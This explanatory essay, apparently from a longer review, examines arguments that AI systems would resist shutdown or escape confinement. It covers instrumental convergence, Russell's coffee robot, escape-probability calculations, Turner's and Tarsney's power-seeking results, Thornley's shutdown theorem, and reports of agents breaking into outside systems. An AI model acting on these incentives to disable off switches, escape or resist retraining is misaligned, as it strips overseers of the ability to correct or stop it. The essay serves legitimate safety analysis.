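Hägele and colleagues tested models that reason at length before they answer, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The tasks included science questions, faults in real software and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of a model's error when the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which explains some of this. But longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones,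 though about as accurate. The questions themselves might still explain this, since a long argument can make more of the wrong answers look plausible.

The effect of model size depended on the difficulty of the task. In the Qwen3 family, which has models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were less incoherent than small ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions they were about as incoherent or somewhat more so, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

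On one safety question, about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues picked this example because it was among the most variable, so it isn't typical, but it shows the risk of inferring a settled wish to survive from a single reply.

They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI meant to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still think that bad goals people train into a system by mistake are a serious danger.

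*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique written soon afterwards, objects to the definition of error-incoherence. The measure is the share of error that comes from variance, so it does not depend on how much error there is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score close to 1, although its behaviour hardly varies. A broken model that gives one answer to every question would count as highly coherent. The critique also argues that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. It adds that the small networks missed the lowest point because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they were heading for a different point, so their bias is a poor proxy for a wrong goal.

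One of the study's authors accepted part of this and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, and describe the effect of long tasks as their most robust finding. The mix of errors is still worth knowing, because companies train models to make fewer errors but not to favor one kind over the other.

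A second critique, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the measurements but argues that they combine different faults. An agent may lose track of an instruction it received thousands of words earlier. It may fail to look up a fact that would have stopped it. Or it may have all the relevant information and weigh it wrongly, which is the only one of the three faults that involves its values. The critique predicts that losing track is the most common fault and proposes testing this by repeating the crucial information just before the decision. If the mistake disappears, the agent had lost track of the information and its values were not at fault. High variance would then be weak evidence about what a system wants.

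Applying the study's result to escape has another problem, because the study compares separate attempts, not the steps within one. Suppose an agent has ten opportunities to leave its box and takes one of them. If the correct result is to stay, its error-incoherence is 0.9, which makes the departure look like an accident. But the agent may have followed a plan steadily for hours during that attempt, and it has still escaped even though it stayed the other nine times.

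## How an ordinary goal can give a reason to leave

Suppose a system does have a goal and pursues it steadily, at least until it finishes the task. Whether it has a reason to leave its box depends on the goal and on what stands in the way. Omohundro (2008), the paper that introduced "basic AI drives", contains the best-known argument that a harmless goal can be enough. Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

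### From chess to bank robbery

The argument assumes that the robot has a goal, can predict roughly what its actions will lead to, and chooses the actions most likely to achieve the goal. Omohundro (2009) says in *AGI-08 Talk* that it doesn't matter what the goal is, or whether engineers built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or something else.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) considers a robot that wants to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent that. If a roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to put copies of itself in several places, to protect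 against damage in any one of them. Its goal is only about chess, so the goal gives it no reason to avoid murder or theft.

A box would be another obstacle to the machine's goal. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro discussed engineers who try to stop a system from improving itself by denying it access to its own code. He said the system would treat this barrier as a problem to solve if changing the code would serve its goal.

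Ordinary chess programs do none of this, because they consider only the board and have no goal beyond the current game. Omohundro's robot can predict what will happen if someone unplugs it, and its goal includes winning future games.

Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. It says that certain instrumental goals would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He argues that an agent whose goal concerns the future can often do more to achieve it by still being there, which gives it a reason to stay in operation even if it places no value on its own survival.

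Escape can follow from the items on Bostrom's list, though it is not on the list itself. A system might need to leave because its operators plan to switch it off or change its goal, or because the resources it needs are outside. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws this conclusion for a superintelligence that people might rewrite or shut down at any moment: "it urgently wants to be somewhere else".

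Bostrom allows for exceptions. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. An artificial agent might similarly have little use for more intelligence if it could get reliable advice. More resources might also not be worth the effort if it lacked efficient technology for acquiring and using them.

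### When the coffee robot disables its switch

On a lecture slide, Russell gives his coffee argument in three steps: the robot must fetch the coffee, it can't do so if it is dead, and therefore it must disable its off switch. The last step depends on what the robot would have to give up to disable the switch.

Suppose the robot values getting the coffee at 1 and failing at 0, and cares about nothing else. It is certain to succeed unless somebody switches it off, which will happen with probability *e*. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 1 − *e*. If it disables the switch, it is certain to succeed but pays a cost *c*, so its expected utility is 1 − *c*. It therefore disables the switch when

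1 − *c* > 1 − *e*, or *c* < *e*

Let *e* be 0.01. If disabling the switch carries no penalty, the robot compares 1 with 0.99 and disables it. If the penalty is 0.02, it compares 0.98 with 0.99 and leaves the switch alone.

Disabling the switch might take time, drain the robot's battery, or risk somebody noticing and taking the coffee away. The robot would also look for the way to stay on that has the fewest drawbacks, and disabling the switch is only one option. Thornley notes that artificial agents might also make promises or threats, copy themselves to new servers, or block people's access to their power source.

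When *c* is zero, the robot acts however small *e* is, because a perfect maximiser will remove even a one-in-a-million risk if it gives up nothing by doing so. But the robot will never give up more than *e* to protect itself. At a risk of 1%, that is a hundredth of the value of a cup of coffee, which is much less than most people would give up to stay alive.

### When the translator leaves its box

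Leaving a box is usually riskier than disabling a switch, because the attempt may fail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that we can't predict what an AI will do just from knowing that more power would be useful to it. He says we have to compare its best option for seizing power with its best alternative. That comparison depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, what the AI would gain, what would happen if it failed, and its attitude toward what it would have to do along the way.

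A simple version leaves out the last of these. Let *p*<sub>in</sub> be the system's chance of achieving its goal if it stays inside, *p*<sub>out</sub> its chance once it is outside, and *q* the chance that an attempt to get out succeeds. If the operators delete the system after a failed attempt, then leaving pays only when

*q* × *p*<sub>out</sub> > *p*<sub>in</sub>

Suppose the cuneiform translator would have a 0.99 chance of success outside. If its computer already holds photographs of almost all the tablets, its chance inside might be 0.90, and it should try to leave only if *q* is above 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91. But if it lacks photographs of a third of the tablets, its chance inside might be only 0.05, and it should try to leave if *q* is above 0.05 / 0.99, or about 0.051. With a one in ten chance of getting out, it would try, even though it would expect to fail and be deleted.

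The two cases differ only in the missing photographs, so the operators could remove most of the translator's reason to leave by supplying them.

The result also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If the operators put the translator back, trying to leave is worth *q* × *p*<sub>out</sub> + (1 − *q*) × *p*<sub>in</sub>. This is greater than *p*<sub>in</sub> whenever the translator's chances are better outside, however small *q* is. A translator with a 0.90 chance inside and a better one outside would try a door that opened one time in a thousand. Deleting it after a failed attempt would discourage it, unless the operators were going to delete it tomorrow anyway. Then *p*<sub>in</sub> would be close to zero, and almost any chance of escape would be worth taking.

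### A second goal

Instead of changing the translator's situation, the designers could change what it wants. Suppose they give it a second goal, staying inside, which is worth *w* and which it forfeits as soon as it tries to leave. Leaving now pays only when

*q* × *p*<sub>out</sub> > *p*<sub>in</sub> + *w*

If *w* is 1, the translator has no reason to leave even when a third of the photographs are missing. Staying is worth 1.05, while leaving is worth at most 0.99, even if the door is open. A small *w* may not be enough to keep the translator from leaving. If *w* is 0.5, it will leave when its chance of getting out is above about 0.56.

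A goal of respecting people's requests could have a similar effect. Thorstad describes walking his dog, which picks up something disgusting and wants to eat it. When he tells the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to obey and does so. An AI might likewise prefer to keep working until somebody asks it to stop. Thorstad adds that the request itself gives the AI information, since people who urgently want to shut it down may have seen a danger that it missed.

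The designers would have to define "staying inside" carefully. In the talk, Omohundro imagined giving a system a revulsion against changing its own code, and suggested that it might build another program with the changes instead. Similarly, a translator that wanted only to keep itself inside might send out a copy to photograph the tablets. A translator that cared about what its designers meant would recognize that sending a copy violated their intent.

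### The exchange of 2019

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public argument on Facebook that LeCun and Zador's essay started. Russell began with a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell pointed out that the robot's best policy is to press the button, although nobody gave it hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

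Zador questioned whether this is the best policy. He argued that attacking people is risky, because they may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves, and that a robot so powerful that it needn't fear them could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things Russell wants to avoid. Zador argued, in effect, that *c* is high for killing people, which is reasonable. But by proposing the force field, he concedes that the robot has a reason to stop people from using the switch.

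LeCun first replied that the reason ends with the task. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, he wrote, "its self-preservation instinct disappears" and you can turn it off. This is right about the coffee and the courier's parcel, but some jobs last much longer. Carlsmith mentions helping a company grow over five years and managing somebody's retirement savings. He also thinks many useful tasks are too short to give a system much reason to seize power. A system with ten minutes to finish some code may not have time to hack into extra computers and use them.

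Bostrom had already argued that an agent might never stop working on even a limited task. An agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. It can never be completely certain, so it might keep checking, and acquiring resources for more checks, forever. But it would do this only if it had nothing better to do and the checks used up nothing it cared about. Even a slight preference for stopping would eventually outweigh the tiny benefit of another check. Designers could therefore make LeCun's reply true of many tasks, but they would have to make sure the system stops once the job is done.

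LeCun's second reply was that designers can write safeguards into the objective. He thought they would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without them, and compared this to building a car without brakes. The calculation partly supports him, because a penalty of 0.02 for touching the switch is enough to deter a robot that faces a 1% risk of shutdown. Omohundro also recommends adding "prosocial terms" to a system's goal. The people who worry about the chess robot therefore agree that a suitable safeguard would work, but they doubt that designers will think of everything. Richard Mallah, another participant in the exchange, objected that there are too many caveats to spell out. A penalty for harming people, for instance, would not rule out Zador's force field.

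LeCun expected designers to add new terms to a machine's objective when problems appeared, as societies add laws. He thought this would be easier with machines than with people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. But the instrumental convergence thesis also applies to these changes. Omohundro's chess robot would resist engineers who wanted to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. A system that understood LeCun's method could have the same kind of reason to block it as to disable an off switch. The method is much safer if engineers can use it before the system can interfere, or if the system already wants to accept corrections.

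LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones, because otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate, and they don't. But dominance may not be very useful to an animal that lives alone, in which case we can't learn much from the example about goals that are useful. An instrumental goal can be very strong when a lot depends on it. People have no instinct for injecting insulin, but a diabetic will go to great lengths to get some. In an agent that maximises expected utility, an instrumental goal is exactly as strong as its contribution to the final goal. Avoiding shutdown is worth only 0.01 to the coffee robot, which supports LeCun's view, but it could be worth nearly everything to a system about to be deleted with its work unfinished.

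LeCun also replied that even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, and that a second machine with similar computing resources, built only to stop the first, would defeat it. If true, these points would make resistance riskier and less likely to succeed, but they would not remove the first machine's reason for wanting to resist.

### Choosing the wrong objective

The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked in the same exchange why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values. Russell answered that people do it all the time, and gave the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since the company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun thought it showed that people notice bad side effects and correct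 them.

The example supports both of them, but is less reassuring about the systems in dispute. Facebook's engineers could replace the objective because the program that ranked posts did nothing to stop them, and it presumably had no model of them. LeCun remarked that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Agents now work on long tasks and get around obstacles, so the ease of correcting a ranking program in the 2010s is weaker evidence about them.

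The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the argument, thought the main disagreement was over whether people could deal with the gap between a machine's objective and what they really wanted. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not willing to accept even a 0.1% risk to human survival.

Russell's solution is to avoid giving machines a fixed objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, describes a robot whose goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

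Suppose the robot thinks an action has an 80% chance of being worth 1 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −2. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows which case is true and allows the action only when it is good, letting the human decide is worth 0.8. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working.

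This reason depends on the robot's uncertainty and on the human's judgement. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 1, but thinks there is a 5% chance that the human will stop it by mistake, waiting is worth only 0.95. Like the coffee robot with *e* = 0.05, it will then disable the switch if it loses nothing by doing so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring to people is not always best, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

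### Do people fetch coffee like this?

Mitchell addressed power as well as survival in her reply to Hinton in Quanta Magazine, arguing that people sent for coffee don't first try to accumulate all the world's resources. Following the writer Ted Chiang, she suggested that such single-minded machines are modeled on big corporations, which pursue shareholder value whatever the consequences.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a fuller version of the objection by separating the claim that something would be useful for many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. It also matters how far agents will go, since most people want to be paid, but few would rob a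 bank and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

This is a good objection to Bostrom's step from "useful" to "likely to be pursued", but it doesn't show that the usefulness disappears. If people fetching coffee don't seize power because doing so would be wrong and have serious drawbacks, their behavior fits the calculations for agents that have several goals and face such drawbacks. An agent without those other goals might behave differently.

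People also take modest steps to overcome obstacles. Someone locked in a stairwell on the way to the café will try the other doors and then phone for help. Mitchell's example is therefore a stronger objection to the idea that every goal leads to seeking unlimited power than to the idea that an ordinary errand can give a reason to get past a locked door. But people seldom calculate as carefully as the coffee robot. Hardly anyone orders a second coffee in case the first one goes missing, even if they can easily afford it. An AI that pursued its goals in this relaxed way might also ignore a small risk of shutdown.

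Hinton thinks that intelligent agents will derive the subgoal of staying alive, and Fortune (2025) reports his prediction that smart systems will also very quickly seek more control. A year later, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into outside systems. Egan's *Godfather of AI* reports that Hinton then predicted smarter systems would have more complex intentions and more ability to escape control. Ben Goertzel gave Egan a simpler account of the OpenAI and Anthropic agents, which would make them more like the courier than the prisoner. He said that they were not evil and didn't know they were cheating, but were "just trying to complete their goals".

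Hinton's argument convincingly explains how a machine could come to value survival without a survival instinct. It does not establish what every agent will do, because an agent can see that survival is useful and still care more about something else. Hinton himself relies on this when he proposes that developers make AI systems care more about people than about themselves, since that would help only if concern for people could outweigh the subgoal of staying alive.

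The prediction is more reliable for a system with overwhelming power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals is partly true but may predict little, except about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Carlsmith explains that a system that could take over the world easily, and in many ways, would have little to fear from failure and could avoid any method it objected to, so even a slight advantage in taking over might be enough reason to do it. A weaker system has to take failure seriously, and may do better by staying where it is.

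## How many goals give that reason

The chess robot, the coffee robot and the cuneiform translator show that some goals can give a machine a reason to resist shutdown or leave its box. Bostrom's thesis is about a wide range of goals, and a few examples can't establish it, especially when the people who chose them were looking for goals that cause trouble. Goals that cause no trouble, such as wanting to be switched off, are just as easy to think of. There are infinitely many goals of both kinds, so listing them can't show which kind is more common.

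Theorists therefore suppose that they know nothing about a machine's final goals. They give each possible outcome a random value and work out what a machine with those values would do. "Most goals give a reason to leave" then means that a machine with random values would probably prefer to leave. The random values represent our ignorance of what a machine's goals are, not how companies choose them.

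### One outcome inside, nine outside

Suppose a machine runs the payroll of a shoe factory. If it stays in its box, the only possible outcome is that it keeps running the payroll. If it leaves, it can bring about any one of *k* other outcomes. We draw a value for each of the *k* + 1 outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have zero probability.

Before the draw, nothing favours one outcome over another, so each has a probability of 1/(*k* + 1) of getting the highest value. Since *k* of them are outside, the probability that the machine's favourite outcome is outside is

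*k* / (*k* + 1)

The probability that the machine prefers to leave is 0.5 if there is one outcome outside, about 0.67 if there are two, and 0.9 if there are nine. It would usually prefer to leave simply because there are more outcomes to choose from outside, even if it didn't dislike the box or the payroll.

A machine that would prefer to be outside may still not risk trying to leave. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an attempt to leave succeeds with probability *q*, and the operators delete the machine if the attempt fails, an outcome we count as worth 0. An attempt is then worth *q* times the value of the best outcome outside, and the machine tries to leave if this is more than the value of staying inside. The best of *k* values drawn evenly between 0 and 1 is *k*/(*k* + 1) on average, so an attempt is worth *q* × *k*/(*k* + 1) on average. This is also the probability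 that the machine would try to leave, because the value of staying has a probability *x* of being below any number *x* between 0 and 1. With nine outcomes outside, the probability is 0.45 if the chance of success is one in two, and 0.09 if it is one in ten.

### Counting differently

The figure of 0.9 counts everything the machine could do inside as one outcome. But the machine might also be able to write any of 90 different poems there, which would make 91 outcomes. If there are *m* outcomes inside and *k* outside, the probability that the best one is outside is *k*/(*k* + *m*), so with 91 inside and nine outside it falls to 0.09. We could also group the outside outcomes. If the machine doesn't care which of the nine it gets, they count as one, and with one outcome inside the probability is back to 0.5.

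The goals might not be random either. Suppose that after training, 95 of every 100 machines prefer staying inside to any other outcome, and only the other five have random values.

| Assumption | Probability that the best outcome is outside |
|---|---|
| One outcome inside, nine outside | 0.9 |
| The nine outside have the same value | 0.5 |
| 91 inside, nine outside | 0.09 |
| 95% of machines most want to stay, and the rest have random values, with one outcome inside and nine outside | 0.045 |

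The calculation is correct in every row, so the disagreement must be about which row resembles a real machine. Bales and colleagues point out that both critics and defenders of the instrumental convergence thesis face this problem, because some of the best-known results against the thesis also assume random desires.

### Shutdown as a dead end

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a more general version of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, the kind of model in Russell's coffee example. They define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many possible reward functions. If each reward is drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places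 has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

Turner and colleagues' theorems do not require evenly spread rewards. Some reward functions make shutdown the best choice for an agent that cares about its long-run average reward. In any such function, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent could reach and remain in by staying on makes staying on the best choice. With nine such states, each reward function that favours shutdown has nine rearrangements that favour staying on. This is what they mean by "most" when they prove that most reward functions favour keeping options open.

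They apply the same idea to confinement, remarking that a physically restrained person has little power because restraint makes most goals harder to pursue. But the theorems require a symmetry in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one with the states relabelled, and they require an agent that looks ahead. An agent that cares only about its next reward is as likely to step towards a dead end as towards a crossroads, if the rewards for the two steps come from the same distribution.

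The theorems concern agents that choose perfectly for whatever reward function they have. A later chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to policies that systems learn. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár also tried to make the goals more realistic. In their model, a trained agent may have any reward function that would have made it perform perfectly in training, with each equally likely. Training therefore doesn't constrain the value of situations the agent has never met, so the swapping argument applies to them, and the agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

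Thorstad objects to treating these reward functions as equally likely. If you came across somebody's pet albino snake, unattended, you probably wouldn't steal it, even if you had never been in that situation, because you have learned about theft in general. Under the model's assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be as likely to steal the albino snake as to walk away. This is a good objection for language models, which do carry lessons from familiar cases to new ones. It is weaker for situations that differ greatly from anything in training, and a first real opportunity to escape might be one of them.

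### Tarsney on what counts as power

The philosopher Christian Tarsney wanted a result that depended less on the details of the environment. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he considers an agent that maximises expected utility and faces a decision tree, a branching series of choices and chance events with at least three possible outcomes. The agent's values are drawn at random. Tarsney assumes that no outcome has an advantage over another before the draw, that no set of values is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent between all the outcomes. He does not assume that the values are independent or evenly spread.

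Each plan available to the agent gives the outcomes certain probabilities. Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery, and he takes having more power to mean having a wider range of lotteries to choose from. His first finding is that power in this sense is a convergent instrumental goal, to a degree that depends on how we define "wider":

- If one position offers every lottery that another does, and some more besides, a random agent is more likely to choose it than the other, but not certain to.
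- If it extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will choose it with probability 1.
- If it offers a wider range only after we relabel the outcomes, the agent is at least as likely to choose it, but may not be more likely.

Survival usually counts as power by the first definition, because a surviving agent could, roughly speaking, get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing, and it could do other things as well. Leaving a box would also count if the machine could come back and carry on as before. But a machine that broke out might permanently lose its operators' trust, in which case leaving would remove some options while adding others.

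Tarsney's second finding is that many such pairs of options can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. If the machine stays, its operators trust its advice, and it can get them to rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. If it leaves, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, with the other three at 1/6 each. A machine that is easy to please, and values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, should stay, because its expected value is 1 if it stays and rules out the bad outcome, but only 5/6 if it leaves. A machine that is hard to please, and values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, should leave, because its expected value is 1/2 if it leaves and 1/3 if it stays. So we can't say which option offers more power, in any sense that would predict the choice, until we know something about what kind of values the machine is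 likely to have.

The ranking problem matters much less when an agent could gain absolute power. With absolute power, it could bring about any outcome with certainty, including its favourite, so no expected-utility maximiser would prefer another position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict less in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and seeking power is risky. An office assistant that could steal a password also faces rivals and risk, so we can infer little about whether it would steal the password from the fact that doing so would give it more power.

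### Gallow's random superintelligence

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also draws an agent's desires at random, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and first gives her a single choice, with no others to follow. Whatever the two options are, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. So if leaving the box meant ending up in one of nine places by chance, a machine with random desires would prefer to leave only half the time. The figure of 0.9 holds only if the machine can choose where to go once it is out.

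Gallow gets a similar result when there are choices to come. In his example, Sia can each day take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. She takes today's prize only if she prefers it to every later one, which is unlikely. Random desires therefore produce a bias towards options that allow more choices later.

He finds two other biases, one of which is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia will choose between two prizes tomorrow, but could alter her desires today so that she would take the first. Keeping her desires gives her the better of two possibilities, while altering them gives her only one. If the values of all three possibilities are drawn in the same way, keeping her desires is best two times out of three.

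The other bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is the average of the values of its possible results, and averages tend to fall in the middle, so a gamble is less likely to be the best of three or more options. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses the most predictable of three acts 38% of the time and the least predictable 29%. If anything, this bias would count slightly against a break-out whose results were hard to foresee.

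Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources, the other items on Bostrom's list. He uses an example to show that the bias towards later choices does not imply a bias towards survival. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. More plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play.

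Tarsney and Gallow disagree about survival largely because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney's agent cares only about how things end up, so surviving and doing nothing can't leave it worse off. Gallow's agent, Sia, may also care about how she got there, and might prefer being destroyed to surviving and sitting idle even if the rest of the world would be the same. Gallow thinks we should allow for such preferences, since we are supposed to know nothing about what she wants. That is fair if we know nothing, but most jobs people give machines are about results, such as a translated tablet or a finished payroll, and Tarsney's description fits those better.

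Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. The three biases he identifies are real, but he concludes that they give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues for a reason to avoid shutdown without drawing goals at random. It starts from the fact that people can override a machine at any moment. An early shutdown makes a machine less likely to achieve any goal that takes time, however common such goals are, so the argument doesn't require a way to count goals. It applies only to a machine that regards its goal as settled and doesn't expect people's interventions to correct its mistakes. Clark also accepts that an argument can identify an incentive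 but can't predict what the machine will do if it doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

### A reason to leave rather than do what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with another action. In his example, a man called Brett has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison, almost whatever he wants. This should worry Brett's neighbours only if those are likely to be his only two choices.

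Bostrom's claim that agents would have reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources has the same gap. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but agents will rarely face that choice. The dangerous claim is that almost any goal gives a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones, and Sharadin thinks this is false. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop, a million dollars will help him no more than one dollar.

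A million dollars would arguably help him a little, since he could send for gum from elsewhere if the shop had run out. A perfect maximiser would take even that tiny advantage if there were no downside, just as the coffee robot would disable its off switch if it could do so without any downside. But such a small advantage gives only an extremely weak reason, and Sharadin suspects that most reasons of this kind for doing something dangerous would also be extremely weak.

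His point also applies to escape. A machine may have a strong reason to leave if its operators would otherwise delete it, but no reason to leave if it could stay in a box that contains everything it needs. The claim that most goals give a reason to leave is therefore incomplete until we say what would happen if the machine stayed.

### Keeping one's goals and improving oneself

Gallow found the most support for Bostrom's claim that agents will try to keep their goals. This claim matters for escape because a machine might leave to prevent its operators from retraining it. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means to it. But an agent that gives up a goal may have pursued it perfectly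 well until then, and afterwards it no longer has the goal, so it isn't irrational for not pursuing it.

The argument is more convincing for an agent that simply drops a goal than for one that can see the change coming. If the payroll machine learns on Monday that its operators will retrain it on Friday, it still has its present goal until then, and it can compare what will happen to the payroll if it lets them go ahead with what will happen if it prevents them. That comparison may give it a reason to act, even if giving up the goal of its own accord would not have been irrational.

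In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib assumes the opposite, that an AI does care whether its goals survive, and argues that this would often be a reason for it not to make itself more intelligent. Like the people who built it, an AI that builds a more capable successor may end up with one that doesn't want what its maker wants. Suppose training rewarded the first AI for producing paperclips, but it came to value bending metal into their shape. It trains a successor with the same rewards, and the successor discovers that casting paperclips is quicker and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but to the first AI this is a disaster, because it uses up metal that could have been bent.

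Exact copies would avoid this problem, unless the goal refers to the AI itself. If each copy wants to bend the metal itself, making a copy creates a competitor. Salib expects such goals to be common, because training generally rewards a system for what it does and not for what others do. This also weakens one of the usual reasons for escape, since a machine with such a goal would gain little by sending a copy of itself out of the box and might lose by it.

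Whether an AI holds back from improving itself would depend on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising that an improved system might have different goals, and making sure the goals stay the same. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest and removing it is the hardest. If so, an AI would understand why it should hold back before it could improve itself, and would hold back until it could keep its goals from changing.

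Salib's argument weakens the claim that self-improvement is useful for almost any goal, but it also suggests a possible motive for escape. An AI that feared being replaced by an improved version would have a reason to get away from engineers planning to upgrade it.

### Thornley's theorem about the button

Thornley takes a different approach, and asks what follows if an agent has any preference at all about being shut down. In his model, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that somebody will press it, or make it more likely. He makes six assumptions about the agent:

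1. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options there are.
2. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. It prefers a higher chance of getting something it likes better.
4. It doesn't mind if probability shifts between prospects it likes equally.
5. It plans by predicting what it would choose at the next step and working backwards.
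6. It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only what happens as a result.

The theorem is that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. If it prefers what it expects after the button is pressed, it will try to get the button pressed. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the law and engineering of stopping AI agents, describes the trade-off that Thornley draws from this and two further theorems. Patience and the ability to tell better options from worse ones make an agent useful, but they can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button, even when that means giving up something else it values.

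Two random values are almost never equal, so nearly every agent that had random values and satisfied the six assumptions would interfere with the button. If shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on gives a choice of nine, nine agents in ten would try to stop the button from being pressed, and the tenth would try to press it.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that has no preference between being shut down and staying on. Thornley and others have proposed building agents that compare only futures of the same length, so that they try to do well in the time they have without trying to get more. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. He describes a simulated world in which an agent collects coins for two steps, but can get three more steps by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses the button so that it can reach a second coin. An agent trained as Thornley and others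 propose is as likely to stop after two steps as after five, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

### What serves one goal and what serves them all

Thorstad thinks the general argument for shutdown resistance goes wrong earlier, when it moves from one goal to a whole agent. The argument shows that, for many goals, staying in operation would make an agent more likely to achieve *that goal*. But an agent acts on all its final goals together. The Oracle AI, for example, cared about both curing diseases and its operators' wishes. So something that helps with one goal may still be worse overall.

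The gap is even wider for the claim Thorstad mainly disputes, that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Destroying humanity would set back most things an agent might care about, from curing diseases to winning at chess against good players. The argument therefore holds only for agents that either place no value on such things or have other goals that outweigh them.

Thorstad makes a related criticism of Thornley's theorem, using the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting but drops it when told to. The dog has an *unconditional* preference for eating the thing and a *conditional* preference for obeying once told. Thornley's theorem covers what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to shut down. Thorstad adds a step in which a person may first make a request, and argues that the request can change the agent's choice in two ways.

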